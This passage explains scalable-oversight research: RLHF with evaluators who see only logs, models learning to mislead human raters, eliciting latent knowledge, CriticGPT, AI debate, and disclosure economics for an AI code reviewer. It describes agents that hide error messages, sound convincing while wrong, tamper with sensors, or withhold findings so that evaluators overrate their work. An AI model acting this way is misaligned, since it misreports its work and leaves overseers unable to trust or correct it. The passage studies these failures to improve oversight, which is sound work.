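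1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, she picks it 88% of the time, so a developer who observes the 88% can work back to the difference of 2. If evaluators see everything, enough comparisons reveal how much better each outcome is than any other. That is all the developer needs to identify the best behaviour.

### What the evaluator thinks happened

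Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what changes when the evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. Call everything that happened the run, s. The evaluator gets an observation of it, O(s), such as a log file. Several runs can produce the same log, so she forms a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), about how likely each of them is. To her, the run appears to be worth the average over those possibilities:

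G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here G(s′) is what run s′ is really worth to her. The developer wants the agent to maximise J, the average of G over the runs it produces, but ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs.

The evaluator overestimates a run when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Compared with some reference behaviour, an agent shows deceptive inflation if it increases both the average overestimate and J_obs. It shows overjustification if it reduces both the average underestimate and J, meaning that it corrects the evaluator's impression but performs worse. An example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

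The paper's main theorem covers cases in which a given run always produces the same observation. Suppose RLHF selects a behaviour that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal behaviour does not maximise J_obs. The selected behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the optimal one. This is because J_obs equals J plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected behaviour has a higher J_obs than the optimal one but a lower J, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

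### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses the agent 5 points, or 6 if it hides the error message. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation.

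Suppose a human overseer sees a log with no error message and thinks it equally likely that the system stopped or that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so she values the log at the average, −2. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and she values it correctly. Hiding the error therefore lowers the actual value from −4 to −5 but raises her estimate from −4 to −2.

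The table gives average values for two versions of the example. In one, the CUDA installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure is 50%. In the other, it succeeds 10% of the time and her suspicion is 90%.

| Agent's choice after the drivers | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% success) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
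| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the agent should try it and show any errors, but RLHF selects a policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. When the installation rarely succeeds, the agent should stop without trying it. But because the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log, RLHF selects a policy that tries the installation anyway and shows the errors, even though it will probably fail. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to avoid looking as if it had hidden something.

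More suspicion solves the problem only in the version with 50% success, where RLHF stops favoring hiding errors once her suspicion exceeds five-sixths (about 83%). With 10% success, RLHF doesn't select stopping at any level of suspicion. Below 83% it selects hiding errors, and above 83% it selects the attempt that will probably fail, with its errors visible.

An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would judge it correctly on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The agent's behaviour also changes during training, so the evaluator would have to keep updating her beliefs about it.

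The clinics' coding agent could have learned something similar if its developer had trained it on maintainers' approvals. A conversion script that silently skips the appointments it cannot convert produces a cleaner log than one that stops with an error.

### Allowing for the evaluator's view

A developer who knows what the evaluator sees and believes can try to correct for her partial view. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can either install the NumPy package, which is worth 5 points, or skip the step. A successful installation leaves no message in the log. When the evaluator sees no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent installed NumPy, so she values the log 0.5 points above skipping. A learning system that is given the 10% figure and has learned the value of skipping from other logs can divide 0.5 by 0.1 to recover the 5 points.

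The same correction can fail in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. If the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, her choices reveal only their average value, 10. The system could conclude that both are worth 10, or that success is worth 30 with error messages off and −10 with them on, because her choices would be the same either way. Under the second interpretation, the agent should always turn off error messages.

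Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. If B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs, the ambiguity consists of every change G′ to the values that satisfies B·G′ = 0 and could come from rewards for individual states. When zero is the only such change, feedback determines the true values up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can determine them without further assumptions.

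The paper also tests the correction on four simulated versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's partial view learned the right behaviour in three. According to the paper, one of the three successes was luck, because ambiguity remained.

In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. The paper proves that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values. But the errors in the beliefs may have to be very small. If the system assumed 20% instead of 10% in the NumPy example, it would divide 0.5 by 0.2 and value the package at 2.5 points, half its true value.

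People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a computer did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs about features, such as whether the tests passed or data was lost. The paper recalls an experiment in which people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about the mistake could treat the viewers' approval as approval of grasping, not of what the hand did.

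This works if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If the maintainer always assumes that passing tests mean intact data, it is impossible to tell from her feedback how much she values each one. Since nobody has a full list of the features a person uses, Lang and Forré propose building a broader substitute from the internal representations of large AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

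The learning system may have a partial view too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a system that has to infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, from noisy observations. Collecting more human comparisons shrinks the part of the paper's error bound that comes from having too few of them, but not the part that comes from the system's faulty model of the situation. A developer could therefore pay for many more ratings and the system could still learn the wrong values.

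Lang and colleagues leave out agents that describe their own work to the evaluator, such as one that manages the evaluator's savings and tells her they are growing. The set-up in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) can include such agents, because the assistant's actions can directly affect what the person observes. This set-up is closer to the position of an overseer who relies mainly on a report written by an AI system.

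### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes models better at convincing people than at being right. Its seven-billion-parameter models are small and old by current standards, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators could consult the whole passage or program, so their main limitation was time.

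For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one based on people's ratings of chatbots and a specific one based on judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table gives results for 250 questions or problems per task.

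| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They did not put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

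In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results. They found in the code that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, which in roughly 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

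Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. They attribute the original problem in this setting entirely to the missing text. However, when they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the prompt must therefore explain part of the difference.

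*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say shortening texts is common in training and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. But the evaluators did have the passage, and the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice.

The critics did not repeat the human study or the other two training runs. For programming, they found milder flaws, such as about a third of the problem descriptions being cut off, and would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The original results still show that people approved more of these models' mistakes after training. The results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what can happen when the judge used in training cannot see the source material.

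### Eliciting latent knowledge

A developer could ask the AI system what happened instead of modelling the evaluator's beliefs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why it is hard to train a system to answer honestly when nobody can check its answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they would like best. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so it contains the latent knowledge that the evaluators need.

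The obvious approach is to add a component, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developer trains it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer and hopes it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. When tampering fools people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

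If people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator both score 1,000. If people get ten wrong, the human simulator still scores 1,000 because it copies their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 990. Mistakes in the training data therefore favour the human simulator, even though it is the wrong reporter.

More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even if the system could fool every camera. They also dislike the idea of people protecting the diamond from their own security system by continuing to add sensors. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

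Looking for signs of dishonesty inside a model may not be enough either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the team's own RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no internal representation of its programs being wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

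### Adding a reviewer with a fuller view

An automated reviewer that reads the agent's commands as well as the log could correct the evaluator's judgements. In the CUDA example with 50% success, suppose the reviewer exposes a share d of hidden failures and raises no false alarms. The evaluator values an exposed failure correctly at −5 but still values an unexposed one at −2. On average, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 − 1.5d, compared with 3.5 for showing them. RLHF therefore stops selecting concealment once the reviewer exposes more than two-thirds of hidden failures.

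This assumes that the evaluator learns nothing from a clean review. If she sensibly treats it as evidence, the reviewer has to expose more hidden failures, over 80% of them, to remove the incentive to hide errors. At exactly 80%, a clean review should lower her suspicion from 50% to about 17%. An unexposed failure then looks like 0, and hiding errors again appears to be worth exactly 3.5.

The result of training then depends on whether the reviewer's own reports are accurate. Suppose a company trains the reviewer on maintainers' ratings of its reviews. A maintainer sees the review but not the defects it missed, so a review that reports no defects can look as good to her when the change is faulty as when it is sound. If she is suspicious of such reviews, the reviewer might learn to add trivial findings to show that it read the files. Reporting no defects in a faulty change would be deceptive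 inflation, and adding trivial findings would be overjustification, in both cases by the reviewer instead of the author of the change.

The company could instead train the reviewer on changes with known defects, where the labels are correct. But a reviewer that reports everything it detects might score the same on those changes as one that reports only what an expert would have noticed. The two would differ on defects that experts miss, which is where the overseer most needs the reviewer. OpenAI tolerates more false alarms in training than in deployment, but this alone does not distinguish between the two reviewers.

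The company could also pay for full checks of a sample of the work the reviewer had cleared. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest mixing expensive evaluations based on everything the agent did with cheaper ones based on a partial view.

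## Critique and debate as ways to inform a weaker judge

A reviewer that sees more than the overseer helps her only if it can explain what it has learned in a form she can use. The simplest way is a critique, in which a model describes what is wrong with a piece of work and a person decides whether the objection is right. This should help because checking an objection is usually easier than thinking of it. If somebody tells the maintainer that running the clinics' conversion script a second time shifts every appointment again, she can test that in a few minutes.

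### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they could read the model's critiques. In an early trial, people working alone found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary, compared with 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and they took about six minutes in each case. However, these people were paid to look for flaws, and some of the flaws they found were trivial.

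Saunders and colleagues also measured whether a model describes all the flaws it can detect. They trained one model both as a discriminator, which scored how likely a summary was to contain a flaw, and as a critic, which described a flaw. They then used each ability to choose between two summaries written for the same question. In the first method, they picked the summary that the discriminator scored as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, and they picked the one whose critique a person judged less serious, counting an invalid critique as least serious of all. The discrimination-critique gap is the difference in quality between the summaries that the two methods picked.

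Suppose one summary in every pair is sound and the other leaves out something important. If the discriminator picks the sound one 80% of the time and choices based on the critiques are right 65% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. In some pairs, the model's score reveals a flaw that its critique does not.

Saunders and colleagues found a gap of this kind on the summaries, and it was about the same size for small and large models. On simpler tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading comprehension. A negative gap is possible because a person checks every critique, which lets the model benefit from a lucky guess. The positive gap on summaries may exaggerate how much the model detected but left out of its critiques. For instance, it could have recognised a careless writer's style without detecting any particular mistake.

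Because of this, an overseer can miss information even before any filter runs. The clinics' reviewer might put the chance of a serious defect in the pull request at 70% and still be unable to write a comment explaining why. The maintainer would then get a clean review even if the reviewer posted every finding it had written. If she saw only the score, she might order a trial run, but she could not use it to locate the defect or to argue with the reviewer.

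Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Its accuracy improved when it wrote many critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, but levelled off below the accuracy of its direct score. They acknowledge that their approach does not deal with flaws a model cannot put into words, a difficulty they connect with eliciting latent knowledge. Such flaws could also distort training, because rewarding work that survives critique does nothing to discourage flaws that the critic detects but cannot explain.

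These models learned only from human examples and are several generations old, so the size of the gap they showed is now mainly of historical interest.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI next applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on short Python programs. The training used RLHF, which depends on people judging the critiques, and people have trouble noticing what a critique has missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one problem that a good critique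 should mention.

Inserting bugs also lets researchers measure recall. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

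McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poorer results mainly to their shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. This is their impression from reading the reviews, but it suggests that attention gaps mattered even when people had most of an hour.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and quibbles. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest sum of the reward model's quality score and a bonus for each passage of code it criticised. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which raises recall and lowers precision. The researchers did not know which balance would help human evaluators most.

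In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could edit them. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and they contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. This suggests that an overseer who edits an automated reviewer's list probably won't supply much of what the list leaves out.

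CriticGPT could not open other files or explore a repository, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines. OpenAI's later code reviewer reads whole repositories and runs code, so CriticGPT's results are weak evidence of how well current reviewers perform. Inserting known bugs into code is still a good way to test a reviewer.

### How debate and consultancy work

A critique gives the overseer only one side of the argument. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method should favour the truth if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

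*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and writes down how likely each one seems. The debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds, the judge comments or asks questions and gives new probabilities, then the debaters reply in turn. The judge decides when to stop.

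The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who expects another round to raise p from 80% to 90% should continue, because the log term would rise by 0.17 and the penalty by only 0.05. Going from 95% to 97% would raise the log term by only 0.03, so the judge should stop. The penalty makes the judge use attention sparingly, as a busy overseer has to.

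Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In this experiment, the consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge got the same amount of text per round either way. Consultancy is closer to the maintainer's position, since she has only one reviewer, but it is a pessimistic model because a useful reviewer should be right far more than half the time.

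### A judge who cannot read the source

Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories roughly 27,700 characters long. The experts could read the whole story, but the judge could not. The researchers chose only questions that every reader in an earlier test had answered correctly with unlimited time. The questions were therefore not hard for people with the text, so the setup models an access gap.

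The judge could still read short extracts from the story. Each debater could use up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations, which the interface highlighted to show that they matched the story word for word. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round.

Certification prevents an expert from inventing a passage, which a judge without the story could not otherwise detect, but the expert can still choose a misleading one. In a debate, the opponent can respond by quoting the sentence that changes its meaning, but in consultancy nobody else has the text. Similarly, the clinics' reviewer could quote last year's incident report, and software could check the quotation against the tracker. The maintainer would then know the words were genuine without needing a login, but she would not know whether a later entry listed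 a different cause unless a second reviewer with access had a reason to tell her.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Before hearing any arguments, they nearly always gave each answer close to a 50% chance. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and used fewer quotations. The experiment had only 19 participants, most of them university debaters, and the researchers added consultancy partway through, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched.

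The judges' mistakes suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy might grow with more skilful experts. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant might do more often. When GPT-4 played the experts, however, judges did no better in debates than in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear.

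Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on stories from the same collection. They also presented the two answers in both orders so that a judge's preference for the first answer would not distort the results. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, and were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This fits the idea that skill helps the honest side more, at least when the debaters can quote a text that contains the answer.

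### A judge who can read everything but knows less

Quotations help much less when the judge already has all the material but cannot tell whose reasoning is correct. To study this gap in understanding, researchers give a less able or less expert judge the same information as the debaters.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones on a range of tasks. Debate outperformed consultancy, but they warn that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. They write that it would be strong evidence for debate if it clearly outperformed a judge answering alone without the source article, or even matched a judge who had the article, but they saw neither result. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*,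 cite the same study as evidence that debate can be worse than letting the judge answer directly when nobody withholds information.

Jiang and colleagues tested debate on 620 expert-level questions from science and other fields, all chosen because two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, two much weaker models, answered 19.6% correctly by themselves and 49.2% when the strong models debated. Choosing at random between the strong models' answers would have given 50%. The judges got 57.0% right when they instead read separate arguments that the two models had written without seeing each other's. In this experiment, the exchange of rebuttals seems to have made the right answer harder to recognise.

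Human judges did better in a 2025 experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims before and after reading AI arguments. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, over 448 sessions of each. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. These judges started with real opinions, which makes the result more relevant to overseers than experiments in which a small language model plays the judge. However, a claim about a vaccine may be much easier for a layperson to follow than an argument about a database.

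The table compares the experiments. The figures are not directly comparable because the questions differ.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Judge alone | Debate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | The story | About 50% | 84% | 74% with one consultant |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Expertise | 61–63% | 70.1% | 60.0% with one consultant |
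| Jiang and colleagues | Ability | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% with two separate arguments |

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A long argument can be too much for a judge to check, even if each step is simple. Debate can reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose one debater gives an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

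Debate exposes an error only if the opponent knows where it is. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but if it guesses which half of the argument to challenge in each of ten rounds, its chance of reaching the error is 1 in 1,024. It could tell the judge that the argument must contain a mistake, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

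The clinics' coding agent could make such an argument without meaning to deceive anyone. It might defend the conversion with hundreds of small, reasonable-looking claims about individual functions. An automated reviewer that suspected a fault but could not find it would lose the debate, and the maintainer would approve the change. The problem therefore limits what an overseer can learn even from an honest reviewer.

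In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other system, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it does not have to identify the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that point.

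Suppose an argument needs 50 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 98% chance of being correct. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without locating a flaw. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it will have trouble showing that any particular estimate is too low.

But if the right figure for each step is 99%, the whole argument has a 61% chance of being sound, so an error of one percentage point per step changes the verdict. The proposal therefore needs a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the work as analyzing when such debates remain reliable despite obfuscated arguments. The stability assumption may well fail for software, where one wrong step out of hundreds can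 corrupt a database. Jiang and colleagues also consider verification an open problem.

### Letting the advisers resolve their disagreement

Debaters have to defend their assigned answers even after hearing a convincing objection. Jiang and colleagues propose disagreement resolution, a method that lets models change their answers. Two models start with different answers and explain them. In each round, both look for the crux, the specific premise or step that causes the disagreement, and then each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

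With this method, judges answered 62.1% of the same 620 questions correctly, 12.9 percentage points more than with debate. It did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets. But an overseer who ignored the discussion and always accepted the stronger model's answer in each pair would have got 64.6% right. She would need to know which model was stronger, which she might learn by testing both on questions with known answers.

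The method also leaves the judge with little to do. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the one judge that was checked accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on a wrong one 36% of the time and disagree 4% of the time. A judge who accepts every agreed answer and guesses on the rest will be right 62% of the time. Resolving every disagreement correctly would raise that only to 64%. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judge has formal authority, but the models have nearly all the real authority.

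Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. One pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, often fell into it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. An overseer would have been better off seeing their original disagreement than their consensus. Judges got only about 38% of those questions right after the models resolved their disagreement, compared with about 57% after reading the models' separate arguments.

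Disagreement resolution assumes that both models are honest and that their confidence roughly matches their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues say that a fundamentally dishonest model would undermine both disagreement resolution and debate. With the same pair of models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate did better by about 3 points for the stronger ones. All the judges were language models, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also accept nearly every consensus.

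### Accepting only what passes a check

A judge can avoid relying on persuasion by accepting a claim only after testing it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) adapt interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person. She may ask the model anything, but only the checks she carries out count as evidence. She accepts the claim when enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of time.

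Each check needs a known limit, q, on the chance that a false claim would pass it if the person made no mistakes. Let c be the lowest probability that she carries out the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. If she wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, she accepts when the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose q is one-half and she never makes mistakes. Each pass then doubles the evidence, so she accepts after the fifth pass, when it reaches 32.

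If she carries out only 90% of the checks correctly, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and she needs six passes. The 5% limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to mislead her. But a mistake may also make a true claim fail. If the model always answers adequately, she is guaranteed only a 0.9^6, or about 53%, chance of accepting a true claim. More checks therefore protect her against false claims but lead her to reject more true ones.

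Splitting a hard check into easier ones can improve this trade-off. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The person could multiply them again, but might make a mistake. Freivalds' test instead multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results, which takes less work and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Under the effort and error rates they assume, five such tests limit false acceptance to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the multiplication once. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product is slightly lower, at 91.1% rather than 93.8%.

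The method can be impractical when a false claim has only one weak point. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who checks random requirements from a list of 100, such as whether two sessions with the same speaker overlap. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. An organiser who gets 90% of checks right would need more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% standard. The organiser can follow up suspicious answers without losing the guarantee by mixing questions prompted by the conversation with random ones, but each passed check is then weaker evidence.

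The maintainer could use this approach to compare randomly chosen appointments before and after the conversion. If she makes no mistakes, 29 correct appointments in a row are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the possibility that a tenth or more are wrong. She would learn little about a fault that affects one appointment in a thousand, and nothing about the laboratory, because she tested a claim about only the appointments in the table. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees may not cover claims about how a program behaves on every input, which include much of what a code reviewer would like to establish.

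The researchers have not tested the method with people. In their simulations, a second language model stood in for the verifier and used its own judgment, rather than the evidence rule, to decide when to accept an answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 7 of 47 wrong initial answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 101 of 151 correct ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the correct ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model.

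These results cannot confirm or refute the guarantee, but they show how unreliable a weaker verifier's acceptance can be when it rests on conversation alone. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which people review the same claims in one large check, in small checks with all the evidence supplied at the start, or in small checks with evidence supplied on request. This would help separate the benefit of smaller checks from the benefit of being able to ask questions.

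## Mandatory disclosure of the reviewer's findings

The maintainer can test only the claims she receives, and the clinics' reviewer reported only two of its twelve findings to her. Her organisation could require the reviewer to disclose all its findings before she approves anything. The organisation should first check whether it needs this rule, because economists have shown that a well-informed party will sometimes reveal everything voluntarily.

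### When silence is bad news

The classic argument concerns sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Its usual sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. The salesman can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, whereas nobody can check the claims of the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model.

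Suppose the quality of a code change is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The reviewer knows the value and can prove it with test results. It wants the change approved, so it tries to raise the maintainer's estimate of the quality as much as possible. If the maintainer assumed that a change was average whenever the reviewer stayed silent, the reviewer would prove the quality of every change above 0.5 and hide the rest. The hidden changes would average 0.25, so the maintainer would lower her estimate to 0.25. The reviewer would then gain by proving the quality of changes between 0.25 and 0.5 as well. This process repeats until the reviewer would hide only the quality of the very worst change.

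Economists call this process unravelling. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that concealment doesn't pay because the receiver assumes the worst. If code review worked this way, the maintainer would need no disclosure rule, because she could reject any change that the reviewer had not proved to be sound.

The argument fails when the reviewer might have no evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting later earnings. In his model, a manager who has bad news can pretend to have no news. Similarly, an overseer who sees a clean review may not know whether the reviewer examined the change and withheld its findings, or had none to report because it skipped the important files or lost access to the rest of the repository.

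Let p be the probability that the reviewer has evidence. It proves the quality of changes above some threshold t and stays silent about the others. After silence, the maintainer has to average over the changes that the reviewer could not assess, which are worth 0.5 on average, and those it hid, which are worth t/2. A reviewer with a change exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so t must equal her estimate:

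t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). It is a special case of an equation that *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adapts from earlier work by Jung and Kwon.

| Chance that the reviewer has evidence | Stays silent below | Share of changes met with silence | Share of silences that hide evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
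| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the maintainer merges any change whose quality she estimates at 0.3 or higher. If the reviewer has evidence half the time, she estimates the quality at 0.41 when it reports nothing, and she merges the change even if the reviewer has found that its quality is only 0.1. If she knows that the reviewer has evidence 90% of the time, her estimate falls to 0.24 and she refuses. Proof that the reviewer examined the change, even without its findings, therefore reduces what it can gain by staying silent.

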